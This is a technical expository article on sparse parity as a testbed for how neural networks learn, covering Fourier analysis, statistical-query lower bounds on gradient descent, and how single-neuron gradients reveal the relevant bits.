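# Sparse parity as a testbed for how neural networks learn and what they compute

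## The sparse parity task and what a testbed is for

Sparse parity is a classification task from computational learning theory. The label of a random string of bits depends on only a few of the bits, and the learner does not know which. Theorists have long used it as an example of a problem that requires very little data but a lot of computation. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. Neural network researchers adopted sparse parity because they know the correct rule exactly and can compare it with what the trained network computes.

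### The task

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) defines the task on inputs x with n bits, x₁ to xₙ, written as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. Each bit is an independent fair coin flip. A hidden set S contains k of the bits, called the relevant bits. The label y is the product of the relevant bits, so it is −1 when an odd number of them are −1, and +1 otherwise. This function is an (n,k)-parity, and it is sparse when k is much smaller than n. The learner receives pairs (x, y) and has to predict y on new inputs, which in practice means finding S.

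Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, offer a picture of the same thing: n switches on a wall, k of which control a light bulb. Flipping any one of those k toggles the bulb, whatever the position of the others. (The streaming parity task, which Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, gave to recurrent networks, is a different problem. There the network reads bits one after another and tracks the parity of all of them, so it has no hidden subset to find.)

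With n = 4, k = 2 and S = {1, 3}, the label is y = x₁x₃, and the task is small enough to write out in full. The last two columns multiply the label by two guesses a learner might try, x₁ and x₁x₂. The first is one of the two relevant bits, and the second multiplies that bit by an irrelevant one.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | y = x₁x₃ | y · x₁ | y · x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
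| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
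| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

A product is +1 where guess and label agree and −1 where they differ. From here on, "correlation" means the average of such a column, which equals the share of inputs on which the two agree minus the share on which they differ. Both columns contain eight +1s and eight −1s, so both correlations are zero. Predicting with x₁ is right half the time, the same as predicting with the irrelevant x₂. Predicting with x₁x₂ is also right only half the time, even though it contains one correct bit.

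The same holds for every wrong guess of this kind, and O'Donnell (2021), in a textbook on the analysis of boolean functions, proves it in two steps. First, when we multiply the parity on S by the parity on a set T, any coordinate in both sets appears squared and drops out, since (+1)² = (−1)² = 1. This leaves the product of the coordinates that lie in exactly one of the two sets. In the table, x₁x₃ times x₁x₂ is x₂x₃. Second, because the bits are independent, the average of this product over all inputs is the product of the bits' averages. Each bit averages zero, so the product also averages zero unless T = S, in which case every coordinate drops out and leaves the constant 1. Different parities therefore have correlation 0, a property called orthogonality. Four bits have sixteen parities, counting the empty one, which is always +1, and the label has correlation 1 with x₁x₃ and correlation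 0 with the other fifteen.

These correlations have a name of their own. The Fourier coefficient of a boolean function f on a set T is the average of f(x) times the parity on T. Every boolean function is a weighted sum of parities with its Fourier coefficients as the weights, and for a function with values +1 and −1 the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. The majority vote of three bits, for instance, is

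½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A coefficient of ½ on x₁ means that x₁ agrees with the majority on three quarters of all inputs, so a learner can pick out the relevant bits of a majority one at a time. A parity has a single coefficient of size 1 and zeros everywhere else. A learner that has found two of the three relevant bits in a (50,3)-parity therefore still measures a correlation of zero, just as it would if it had found none.

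### Few examples, many candidates

For n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets S. Identifying one takes about 14 bits, and each label supplies at most one bit. Random examples come close to that rate because a wrong candidate agrees with the label on half of all inputs, so each new example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong candidates left is about 0.02. In general, the number of examples needed to identify S grows like k log n.

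Knowing that 20 examples single out S does little to help find it. The direct method tests every candidate, and the number of candidates grows roughly like nᵏ. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion candidates, even though singling one out still takes only 44 bits of information. Barak and colleagues cite a lower bound of the same order, nᵏ queries, for algorithms that learn only from approximate averages over the data, as gradient descent essentially does.

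Other algorithms can do far better if the labels have no noise. Write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, and the label becomes the sum of the relevant bits modulo 2, which is 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Let cᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 if it does not. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknowns c₁ to cₙ, and the sum of two examples is another valid equation. In the four-bit case, the input 1101 has label 1 and the input 0101 has label 0. Added modulo 2, they give the input 1000 with label 1, so bit 1 belongs to S. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, combines examples in this way until it has isolated every unknown. A few more than n random examples almost always suffice, and the work is on the order of n³ steps, about a million for n = 100, regardless of k. Label noise ruins the method because each addition makes the resulting label less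 reliable. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2018; first appeared in 2000) shows that if each label is wrong with probability p, the sum of s labels is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2p)ˢ. For p = ¼ and two labels, that is 62.5%. With n = 50, isolating one unknown typically takes a sum of about 25 examples, and the probability that the resulting label is right exceeds ½ by only about 1 in 67 million.

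The noisy data still determine S. Blum and colleagues note that searching all 2ⁿ parities for the one with the fewest errors needs only a number of examples proportional to n. But the search takes exponential time, and their own faster algorithm is only slightly better than exponential in n. Cryptographers are confident enough that noisy parity is hard to have built encryption schemes on it. Barak and colleagues found that their networks could still learn sparse parities with a constant fraction of the labels flipped. Gaussian elimination fails under that kind of noise, so gradient training presumably finds S another way.

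### The network and its training

Most of the experiments on sparse parity use a small, old-fashioned network, the two-layer perceptron. It has a hidden layer of r neurons, and r is its width. Each hidden neuron multiplies the n inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones by zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons plus one more bias:

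f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vᵣ ReLU(wᵣ·x + bᵣ) + β.

The sign of f(x) is the predicted label. Such a network can easily represent a small parity. For the four-bit case two hidden neurons are enough:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₃) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₃) − 1.

When x₁ and x₃ agree, one neuron outputs 2, the other outputs 0, and f(x) = +1. When they differ, both output 0 and f(x) = −1. The weights on x₂ and x₄ are zero.

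Training starts from random weights, and nobody tells the network which bits to ignore. A loss function measures how badly the output fits the label; the hinge loss, for example, is 1 − y·f(x) when that number is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a batch of B examples, computes the gradient g of the average loss on the batch, and updates all the weights θ at once:

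θ ← (1 − λ)θ − ηg.

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The factor (1 − λ) is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight shrinks toward zero unless the gradient keeps restoring it. The gradient on a batch is only an estimate of the population gradient, which is the average over the whole distribution of inputs. Larger batches give better estimates.

In online training, every batch is fresh. With n = 50 there are about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, so inputs almost never repeat and memorizing them doesn't help. Accuracy on the training batches is therefore also accuracy on new data, and it starts at the chance level of 50%. In finite-sample training, SGD passes repeatedly over a fixed set of m examples. A network can then fit all m labels and still do no better than chance on new inputs. Sometimes test accuracy improves only long afterwards, which is called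 grokking.

### What a testbed has to offer

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain, from a trained network's weights and neuron activity, how the network arrives at its outputs. Such explanations are hard to test because for most networks nobody knows the right answer. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) identify the lack of ground-truth units as the limit on progress. They train a small language model that lets only a few of its neurons be active at a time, and use those neurons as the reference for comparing two common methods of extracting features. Transcoders, which approximate a layer's mapping from input to output, recovered the neurons' vectors with 52.6% higher cosine similarity than sparse autoencoders, which only reconstruct the layer's output.

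Sparse parity provides a known rule, which is a weaker kind of ground truth than knowing what each neuron does. *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, shows the difference. One family of these networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC considers a 10-parameter network for sequences of two numbers fully understood, and a 32-parameter network for three numbers more or less understood. A 432-parameter network for ten numbers has an accuracy of 95.3%, and substantial effort has not produced a full explanation of it. Such an explanation has to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, and for practical purposes the estimate should be as good as one obtained by running the network on random samples with the same amount of computation. *Miniature mathematical mysteries*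 (Hilton, 2026) still presented these networks as open problems in August. A known rule therefore lets an experimenter check what a network computes, but leaves open how the network computes it. For parity, one can ask whether knowing S makes the weights understandable or only makes the errors easy to count.

Training also has to find the rule, since a network stuck at 50% accuracy has no mechanism to study. Barak and colleagues showed that it can in small cases. They trained fifteen network configurations on every combination of n = 10, 20 or 30 with k = 2, 3 or 4. In every case, for at least one learning rate, at least a fifth of 25 random runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. This is a modest bar, and even the largest of these problems, with n = 30 and k = 4, has only 27,405 candidate sets. How far beyond this size ordinary training keeps working has to be tested by experiment.

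We learn little from reverse-engineering a solution that is available without any learning inside the network. Simple correlations don't help with parity, at least on average over all inputs. Another shortcut would be to compute a set of features fixed before training, so that training only has to weight them. Barak and colleagues give a theorem that limits this shortcut. Suppose there are D fixed features, scaled so that the feature vector has length at most 1, and the weight vector has length at most R. If D·R² is smaller than ε² times the number of candidate sets, then for some set S the hinge loss stays above 1 − ε, while an output of zero on every input already achieves a loss of 1. The theorem is more restrictive when there are many candidate sets. At n = 50 and k = 3, one could supply all 19,600 products of three bits as features and let training put its weight on one of them. A small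 parity in a very wide network may therefore be a weaker test of feature learning than it looks.

A testbed task should allow more than one mechanism, because otherwise a researcher who knows the rule can guess the mechanism without opening the network. On paper, parity allows at least two. The two-neuron network above computes x₁x₃ from a sum, while a network with sixteen hidden neurons can compute it with a lookup table: for each row a of the table, the neuron ReLU(a·x − 3) outputs 1 on that row and 0 on all the others, and its outgoing weight is the label. No test on inputs and outputs could distinguish the two networks. With a finite training set, a lookup table can also cover just the training examples and fail elsewhere. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) includes sparse parity among its test problems because a network can fit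 the labels through accidental correlations in the sample without representing the rule. It is less clear whether networks that do generalize differ much in how they do it, and constructions on paper are a poor guide to that. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a boolean task built from logical ANDs for which theorists had designed solutions, but training arrived at a different one, in which every neuron contributes to every output.

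Finally, the difficulty should be adjustable, so that one can see where a method of reverse-engineering stops working, as ARC could between 32 and 432 parameters. In parity, one can vary n, k, the number of examples, the noise rate and the width, but these do not all have the same effect. Raising n adds irrelevant bits and makes the search longer, but the finished mechanism need not change. The two neurons that compute x₁x₃ when there are four bits would also do so when there are four hundred. Raising k multiplies the number of candidate sets and also enlarges the mechanism, since by Barak and colleagues' count a ReLU network needs at least k hidden neurons to represent a parity of k bits. A richer mechanism therefore takes longer to train, and training may well fail before the mechanism becomes interesting.

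## Why gradient descent fails on parities over many bits

Gradient descent uses only averages over many examples, and for a parity of many bits, nearly every such average is the same whichever bits are relevant. A lower bound on training time follows from this by a short counting argument, though the bound has exceptions, some of which matter when choosing a testbed. Gaussian elimination avoids the problem because it finds the parity by adding individual examples together.

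### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model to study learning algorithms that tolerate noise, in work whose full version appeared in 1998. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) describes the model as follows. In each round, the learner picks a function φ(x, y) of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives a number within a tolerance τ of the average of φ over all inputs. It can use earlier answers to choose the next query, but it never sees an example. The learner must succeed whichever answers within the tolerance it receives.

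Suppose the target is a (50,2)-parity and the learner queries the average of y·x₁x₂. This average is 1 if S = {1, 2} and 0 otherwise, so an answer near 0 rules out one of the 1,225 possible pairs. The learner can test every pair this way, but it cannot run Gaussian elimination, because it receives only averages and has no individual examples to add together.

Each entry of the population gradient is such an average. The derivative of the loss on a single example with respect to one weight is a function of x and y, and it is a valid query once rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A batch of B examples estimates the average of this function with a typical error of about 1/√B, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to batches of roughly 10,000 examples. A two-layer network with 50 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has 5,201 weights and biases, so each training step amounts to 5,201 queries.

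### How many parities one query can detect

Since the label is +1 or −1, y² = 1, and any function of x and y reduces to the form

φ(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)·y,

where a(x) is half the sum of φ(x, +1) and φ(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. The average of a(x) does not involve the label at all. Everything the query can reveal about S is in the average of b(x)·y, which is the Fourier coefficient of b on S.

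By Parseval's identity, the squares of all the Fourier coefficients of b add up to the average of b(x)². That average is at most 1 because b(x) lies between −1 and 1, so at most 1/τ² sets can have a coefficient larger than τ in size. For every other candidate, the average of a(x) alone is a valid answer, the same one the learner would get if the labels were coin flips. One query therefore excludes at most 1/τ² candidates.

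With τ = 0.01, that is 10,000 candidates per query. For n = 50 this gives:

| k | Candidate sets | Least number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 1 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 2 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 24 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | 212 |
| 10 | 1.03 × 10¹⁰ | 1.03 × 10⁶ |
| 25 | 1.26 × 10¹⁴ | 1.26 × 10¹⁰ |

At k = 3 the query count rules out almost nothing, because a single gradient contains thousands of queries. At k = 25 a network with 5,201 parameters needs at least 2.4 million steps with batches of 10,000, assuming that no two queries cover the same candidate. In real training the queries presumably overlap heavily, because consecutive steps make nearly the same ones. For n = 100 and k = 50, the minimum is about 10²⁵ queries, which is too many for any feasible training run.

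In 1994 Avrim Blum and colleagues generalized this kind of count into the SQ dimension, which is roughly the largest number of functions in a class that are almost uncorrelated with one another. Most classes contain many correlated functions, so their SQ dimension is well below their size. Any two different (n,k)-parities are exactly uncorrelated, so the SQ dimension of the class equals the number of candidate sets. For this reason, Edelman and colleagues call sparse parity a maximally hard toy problem.

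The split into a(x) and b(x)·y applies to every loss function. Let f be the network's output. For the square loss ½(f − y)², the derivative with respect to f is f − y. For the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), it is s − ½ − ½y, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). For the hinge loss, it is −y when f lies between −1 and 1, and a constant minus ½y outside that range. In all three, the label is multiplied by −1 or −½. To get the derivative for a particular weight, we multiply by the rate at which f changes with that weight, which does not depend on the label. Changing the loss can change the path that training takes, but the same count applies to every gradient on that path.

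### Parameters, steps, precision and luck

Edelman and colleagues combine the quantities that an experimenter controls into one inequality. Write N for the number of candidate sets. If

P·T / (τ²·δ) ≤ ½N,

then for at least one (n,k)-parity, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights, the weights during the first T steps are statistically independent of the target. The symbols are:

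- P is the number of adjustable parameters, which is the number of queries per step.
- T is the number of gradient steps.
- τ is the largest error in any entry of the gradient. About 1/τ² examples per batch, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to reach it.
- δ is the probability of a lucky start. A researcher who is content with one success in a hundred runs can set δ = 0.01 and get by with a hundredth of the other resources.

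The proof compares the real training run with a reference run that starts from the same weights but has every label set to 0, so it does not depend on S. At each step of the reference run, using the true labels instead would change each entry of the gradient by a Fourier coefficient on S. By Parseval's identity, the square of that change is at most 1/N on average over the candidates for S. The whole run has P·T gradient entries, so the sum of the squares is at most P·T/N on average. If this is small compared with τ²δ, then for some S, with probability 1 − δ, every change is within the permitted error. An adversary who chooses the errors can then cancel all the changes, so that the real run follows the reference path exactly.

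Edelman and colleagues write this out for losses whose derivative is −y plus a term without y, such as the square loss, and they assume that the output changes at a rate of at most 1 with each parameter. For other losses with bounded derivatives, the reference run can follow the a(x) part instead.

For a (100,10)-parity, N is about 17 trillion. For a network with 100 hidden neurons, and so 10,201 parameters, the inequality with τ = 0.01 and δ = ½ guarantees failure for the first 42,000 steps or so. This is only a lower bound, so training may not succeed soon afterwards. Doubling either the number of parameters or the number of examples per batch halves the bound. An experimenter can therefore use a network of size nᵏ, a sample of size nᵏ, or a combination of nᵏᐟ² parameters and nᵏᐟ² examples. Experiments confirm that a wider network can make up for having less data.

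### Networks that do not change their features

Barak and colleagues proved that training that only reweights D fixed features fails on some sparse parity when there are enough candidates, and the same count explains why. If each feature lies between −1 and 1, its squared coefficients over all N candidates sum to at most 1, so those of all D features sum to at most D. For some candidate S, the squared coefficients of the D features therefore sum to at most D/N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an output with a weight vector of length at most R has a correlation of at most R·√(D/N) with the parity on S, so its average hinge loss is at least 1 − R·√(D/N).

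With n = 50, D = 1,000 and R = 10, the correlation can be at most 0.003 for k = 10. For k = 3, the limit is 2.3, which is too large to restrict anything.

When a very wide network is trained in a certain way, its weights barely move from their starting values, and it behaves as if it were reweighting a fixed and possibly infinite set of features. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime. The theorem on D doesn't apply to infinitely many features, but Edelman and colleagues cite a related result showing that learning from any fixed kernel takes on the order of nᵏ examples to reach a small squared error. So a network that learns a sparse parity from far fewer examples must have changed its hidden neurons during training. This is a good reason to use narrow networks or small samples when studying what a network has learned.

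### Random targets and random noise

Two assumptions in the SQ argument look artificial. The errors are adversarial, unlike those in real gradients, and the bound concerns the worst parity for a given algorithm, which may be one that nobody trains on. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) replaces both assumptions with randomness. It uses the cross-predictability of a distribution over functions, which is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn independently from the distribution, where each correlation is computed over random inputs. Two random (n,k)-parities have correlation 1 if they are the same, which happens with probability 1/N, and 0 if they differ, so their cross-predictability is 1/N.

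The theorem concerns gradient descent with a little Gaussian noise added to each update. It assumes that the network size, the number of steps, the learning rate, the range of the derivatives and the inverse of the noise level all grow at most polynomially in n. If the cross-predictability shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial, accuracy cannot stay above 50% by any fixed margin as n grows. For parities, the cross-predictability is 1/N, which shrinks that fast if k grows with n, however slowly. If k stays constant, N is a polynomial in n, and one can build a network with all N products in its first layer. So this kind of training can learn a random k-bit parity if and only if k stays constant as n grows.

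The noise needed to make gradient descent fail is exponentially small in n when the parity is drawn from all subsets of the n bits. Abbe and Sandon point out that Gaussian elimination would still work with that much noise in the labels. The failure therefore comes from the learning method, since the data are enough to determine the parity.

They also give an example where cross-predictability and the SQ dimension disagree. The class contains all 2ⁿ parities and a far larger number of functions that agree with the first input bit on all but n inputs. The parities make the SQ dimension very large, but a function drawn at random from the class is almost always easy, and the cross-predictability is close to 1. A benchmark that draws its targets at random from a "hard" class could likewise end up with mostly easy ones. This cannot happen with sparse parities, because all the functions with a given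 n and k are the same up to a renaming of the bits.

Because of that symmetry, the result also holds for a fixed target. If the starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, renaming the input bits makes no difference to training, so a network that fails on a random k-bit parity fails equally on the parity of the first k bits. But the argument does not apply to the parity of all n bits, because there is only one such function and its cross-predictability is 1.

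### Where precise gradients escape

A batch gives an exact average over its examples. In principle this contains much more information than an SQ answer, and Abbe and colleagues showed in 2021 how to extract it. If a query has the value 0 or 1 on each example, its average over a batch of B examples is a multiple of 1/B, so rounding recovers the exact count as long as the numerical error is below 1/(2B). A learner can then count the examples in a batch that begin with a certain string of bits, lengthen the string over successive batches until exactly one example matches, and read off the rest of that example and its label. Once it has enough examples, it can solve the linear equations.

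They build a differentiable network whose gradients return these counts and whose weights store the results. Let ρ be the rounding error of the gradient. If B·ρ is below 1/8, stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. If B·ρ² exceeds a logarithmic factor, gradient descent can only do what statistical queries can.

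With gradients accurate to one part in a million, a specially constructed network can avoid the SQ bound at any batch size below 125,000, and the bound takes hold only for batches of more than a trillion. Most small experiments therefore fall in the range where the bound does not strictly apply. Ordinary networks won't necessarily avoid it, though, because the construction needs a special activation function and starting weights designed to make the network run another program. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, call such architectures contrived and conjecture that parities remain hard for an extremely broad class of others, but nobody has proved this for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

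### One fixed parity

In the SQ model, a single known function is trivial to learn because the algorithm can just output it. Yet standard networks fail to learn the parity of all the input bits once there are moderately many. Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on images of 13 by 13 grids, where each square was black with probability ½ and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. The network fitted 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Only one set of bits was possible, so the number of candidate sets cannot explain this failure.

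Shoshani and Shamir explain it through the gradient of a single neuron. They train a two-layer ReLU network on the correlation loss, the average of −y·f(x), which is 0 for a network that outputs nothing and −1 for a perfect parity. The derivative with respect to the weight on bit i is, up to the neuron's outgoing weight, the average of

y · xᵢ · [1 if w·x + b > 0, else 0].

Multiplying the parity by xᵢ only adds or removes one bit. The gradient therefore depends on the Fourier coefficient, on a large set of bits, of the function that is 1 when w·x + b is positive.

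The size of this coefficient depends heavily on the weights. If all weights are equal and the bias is 0, the function is a majority vote, and the size of its coefficient on the full parity is about 0.056 for 51 bits and 0.040 for 101 bits. Shoshani and Shamir prove that with Gaussian weights, the average square of the coefficient on k bits is less than 6·e^(−k/4). The typical size is then below 0.0042 for 51 bits and below about 0.000008 for 101 bits.

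To prove this, they write the squared coefficient as an average over two independent inputs x and x′. The random weights then matter only through the probability that both inputs get a positive vote, which depends only on the angle between x and x′. They expand this probability in powers of x·x′. Terms whose power is too low to involve all k bits average to zero, and the remaining terms are exponentially small.

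Shoshani and Shamir show that gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step is unlikely to move soon from small initial gradients to a region with large ones, where it could learn. The gradients are so small compared with the noise that the weights follow nearly a random walk. Their distribution therefore stays symmetric, and under that distribution almost all weights have tiny gradients. After T steps the loss is still within e^(−k/18) of zero, except with a probability of roughly T·e^(−k/18) plus a term that depends on the learning rate. This holds for every fixed parity of k bits.

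The theorem's constants are so weak that it guarantees nothing for 100,000 steps unless k exceeds about 200, whereas networks fail on far smaller parities in practice. The proof also depends on the correlation loss, because the square loss would break the symmetry of the weights. A similar theorem for the square loss covers only a network with a single neuron.

### Starting weights of +1 and −1

The majority vote has a large coefficient on the full parity, so gradient descent may be able to learn it if every starting weight is +1 or −1. Each neuron then takes a majority vote with the signs of some bits flipped. Flipping a bit changes the sign of the coefficient on the full parity but not its size, so every neuron starts with a usable correlation with the target.

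Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues prove in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) that a two-layer ReLU network with random ±1 hidden weights and suitable biases can compute the parity of all n bits without error after a single step of full gradient descent on the outgoing weights, if it has on the order of n⁴ hidden neurons. The result extends to parities that leave out a constant number of bits, but this requires a wider network. If the starting weights are Gaussian instead and the correlation loss is the same, no two-layer ReLU network of polynomial size does better than chance on any parity of at least half the bits after polynomially many noisy gradient steps.

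They also studied intermediate starting weights, made by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the ±1 values. In theory, the full parity remains learnable while σ is at most of order 1/n and becomes unlearnable when σ is a large enough constant. In experiments, they trained all layers of a network with three hidden layers on 50-bit inputs, using the hinge loss, and test accuracy fell as σ rose. The network still learned something at σ = 0.1 and 0.2, but not when the inputs were longer. Learning also failed when a fraction of the ±1 weights were set to zero, or when the weights were drawn from {−2, −1, 1, 2}.

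These results show that the number of possible subsets does not by itself determine how hard a parity is to learn. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50 and just as many ways to choose 47, but the 47-bit parity is much harder for gradient descent starting from Gaussian weights, because the signal in the gradient shrinks as more bits have to act together. At small k a signal remains, and it differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits.

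### Choosing a task that a network can learn

Gradient descent can fail to learn a function even when a small circuit computes it. A chain of k − 1 exclusive-or gates computes a parity of k bits, and Shoshani and Shamir give a ReLU network that does it with k + 1 hidden neurons and modest weights. For 50 bits that is only 51 neurons, but training from Gaussian weights will not find them. The majority of 51 bits usually takes a larger circuit, since the circuit has to count the ones, but majority has a correlation of 0.11 with each bit, which a few hundred examples are enough to detect. Someone designing a boolean task for a testbed should therefore consider both how large the finished mechanism is and whether partial solutions are detectable in averages over the data.

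The number of candidate subsets depends far more on k than on n. Doubling n from 50 to 100 at k = 3 multiplies it by about 8, while doubling k from 3 to 6 at n = 50 multiplies it by about 800. To make the search harder while keeping the network trainable, experimenters should therefore add irrelevant bits first and relevant bits sparingly.

Nearly full parities make poor testbeds even when training succeeds. In the proof by Abbe and colleagues, the hidden neurons keep their random ±1 weights and only the outgoing weights change, so the network reaches perfect accuracy without its hidden layer learning anything about the task. The theorem on fixed features allows this because there are so few candidate parities.

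## How the gradient reveals which bits matter

A hidden ReLU neuron typically outputs zero on about half of all inputs, and those inputs contribute nothing to its gradient. On the other half, single bits can be correlated with the label, even though no single bit of a parity predicts the label over all inputs. Barak and colleagues showed that this correlation can be stronger for the relevant bits than for the irrelevant ones, so a sufficiently accurate gradient at the start of training is enough to identify S.

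### The gradient of a single neuron

Their calculation starts with one ReLU neuron that has no bias and whose n incoming weights all equal 1. Let n be odd, so that the bits never sum to zero. The neuron is then active, meaning that its output is positive, when more than half of the bits are +1. Under the correlation loss −y·f(x), the derivative with respect to the weight on bit i is minus the average of

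y · xᵢ · h(x), where h(x) = 1 if x₁ + … + xₙ > 0 and 0 otherwise.

As with the long parities above, multiplying the label by xᵢ removes bit i from the product if it is relevant and adds it if it is not. So, apart from the minus sign, the gradient on a relevant bit is the Fourier coefficient of h on a set of k − 1 bits, and the gradient on an irrelevant bit is the coefficient of h on a set of k + 1 bits. The order of a coefficient is the number of bits in its set.

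The function h equals ½ + ½Maj(x), where Maj is the majority vote, so its coefficients are half those of majority, except on the empty set. Swapping bits doesn't change the majority, so each coefficient depends only on its order. All relevant bits get one gradient value and all irrelevant bits get another.

The Fourier gap measures how far apart these values are. A function has a Fourier gap of γ at S if its coefficient on every set made by removing one bit from S is larger in absolute value, by at least γ, than its coefficient on every set made by adding one bit to S. If h has such a gap and we estimate each gradient entry with an error below γ/2, the k largest entries in absolute value belong to the relevant bits, so a learner can identify S without testing any candidate sets.

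### Majority on five bits

With n = 5, k = 2 and S = {1, 2}, we can work out the gradient by counting. The neuron is active on 16 of the 32 inputs.

For relevant bit 1, multiplying the label x₁x₂ by x₁ leaves x₂. If x₂ is +1, the neuron is active when at least two of the other four bits are +1, which happens in 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 ways. If x₂ is −1, at least three of the others must be +1, which happens in 4 + 1 = 5 ways. Inputs that leave the neuron inactive contribute zero to the gradient, so the average over all 32 inputs is (11 − 5)/32 = 3/16. Bit x₁ agrees with the label on 11 of the 16 inputs that activate the neuron and on 5 of the other 16, so the average would be zero if the gradient counted both groups.

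For irrelevant bit 3, the product x₁x₂x₃ is +1 on 7 of the active inputs and −1 on 9, so the average is −2/32 = −1/16.

These values are half of majority's coefficients on five bits, which are 3/8 at order 1 and −1/8 at order 3. The gradient of the loss has the opposite sign, so one step with learning rate η raises the weights on bits 1 and 2 by 3η/16 and lowers the other three by η/16. The gap in h is 3/16 − 1/16 = 1/8.

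Here, the gradient on relevant bits is three times as large as on irrelevant bits. In general the ratio is (n − k)/(k − 1), so it grows with n even though both gradients shrink.

### How large a batch the gap requires

Each entry of a batch gradient is an average of B numbers. Each number is −1, 0 or +1, and about half of them are 0, so the average has a standard error of about 0.7/√B. In the five-bit example, the error must stay below 1/16, and the standard error reaches that level at a batch of about 128. Five bits have only 32 possible inputs, so sampling makes no sense there, but the same arithmetic applies to larger n. For n = 51, majority's coefficients give:

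| k | Gradient size, relevant bits | Gradient size, irrelevant bits | Batch at which the standard error is half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 660 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.000073 | 1.7 million |
| 6 | 0.000073 | 0.0000081 | 470 million |

A learner needs roughly ten times as many examples to have about a 95% chance of getting all 51 entries within the permitted error at once.

Parseval's identity explains why the signal fades so quickly. There are about nᵏ⁻¹ sets of k − 1 bits, up to a factor that depends on k, and majority has the same coefficient on all of them. The squares of these coefficients add up to at most 1, so each coefficient is at most of order n^(−(k−1)/2). Barak and colleagues prove that majority's gap is at least 0.03·(n − 1)^(−(k−1)/2) when n ≥ 4k, so for fixed k it shrinks no faster than this. Up to a logarithmic factor, the batch size has to grow like 1/γ²,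 or nᵏ⁻¹. Doubling n therefore roughly doubles the batch size for k = 2 and multiplies it by eight for k = 4.

This is fewer examples than the number of candidate sets, which grows like nᵏ. It does not contradict the SQ lower bound, because every example contributes to n entries of the gradient, and each entry counts as a separate query.

### Odd numbers of relevant bits

The population gradient for this neuron is zero on every weight when k is 3, 5 or any larger odd number. Reversing all the bits of an input reverses the majority vote but leaves a product of an even number of bits unchanged. The contributions of an input and its reverse therefore cancel, so all of majority's even-order coefficients are zero. The same is true of h, except for its constant ½ on the empty set. For k = 3, the gradient depends only on the coefficients of orders 2 and 4, which are both zero. The same cancellation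 happens with any incoming weights as long as the neuron has no bias. Barak and colleagues found that some of their training setups failed for odd k for this reason, and they needed bias terms to break the symmetry.

A bias changes how many bits must be +1 to activate the neuron. With n = 51, all weights equal to 1 and a bias of −6, the neuron is active when at least 29 bits are +1, which happens for about 20% of inputs. For k = 3, the gradient then has size 0.0047 on relevant bits and 0.0002 on irrelevant ones. The standard error falls to half the gap between these sizes at a batch size of about 40,000, which is between the batch sizes needed for k = 2 and k = 4.

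The gap between relevant and irrelevant bits depends on the size of the bias. When all weights are +1 or −1 and n is odd, the weighted sum of the bits is odd, so a bias between −1 and 1 does not change which inputs activate the neuron. Even a larger bias does not guarantee a gap. For n = 5, k = 3 and a bias of −2, the averages are +1/16 for relevant bits and −1/16 for irrelevant ones, which are equal in size.

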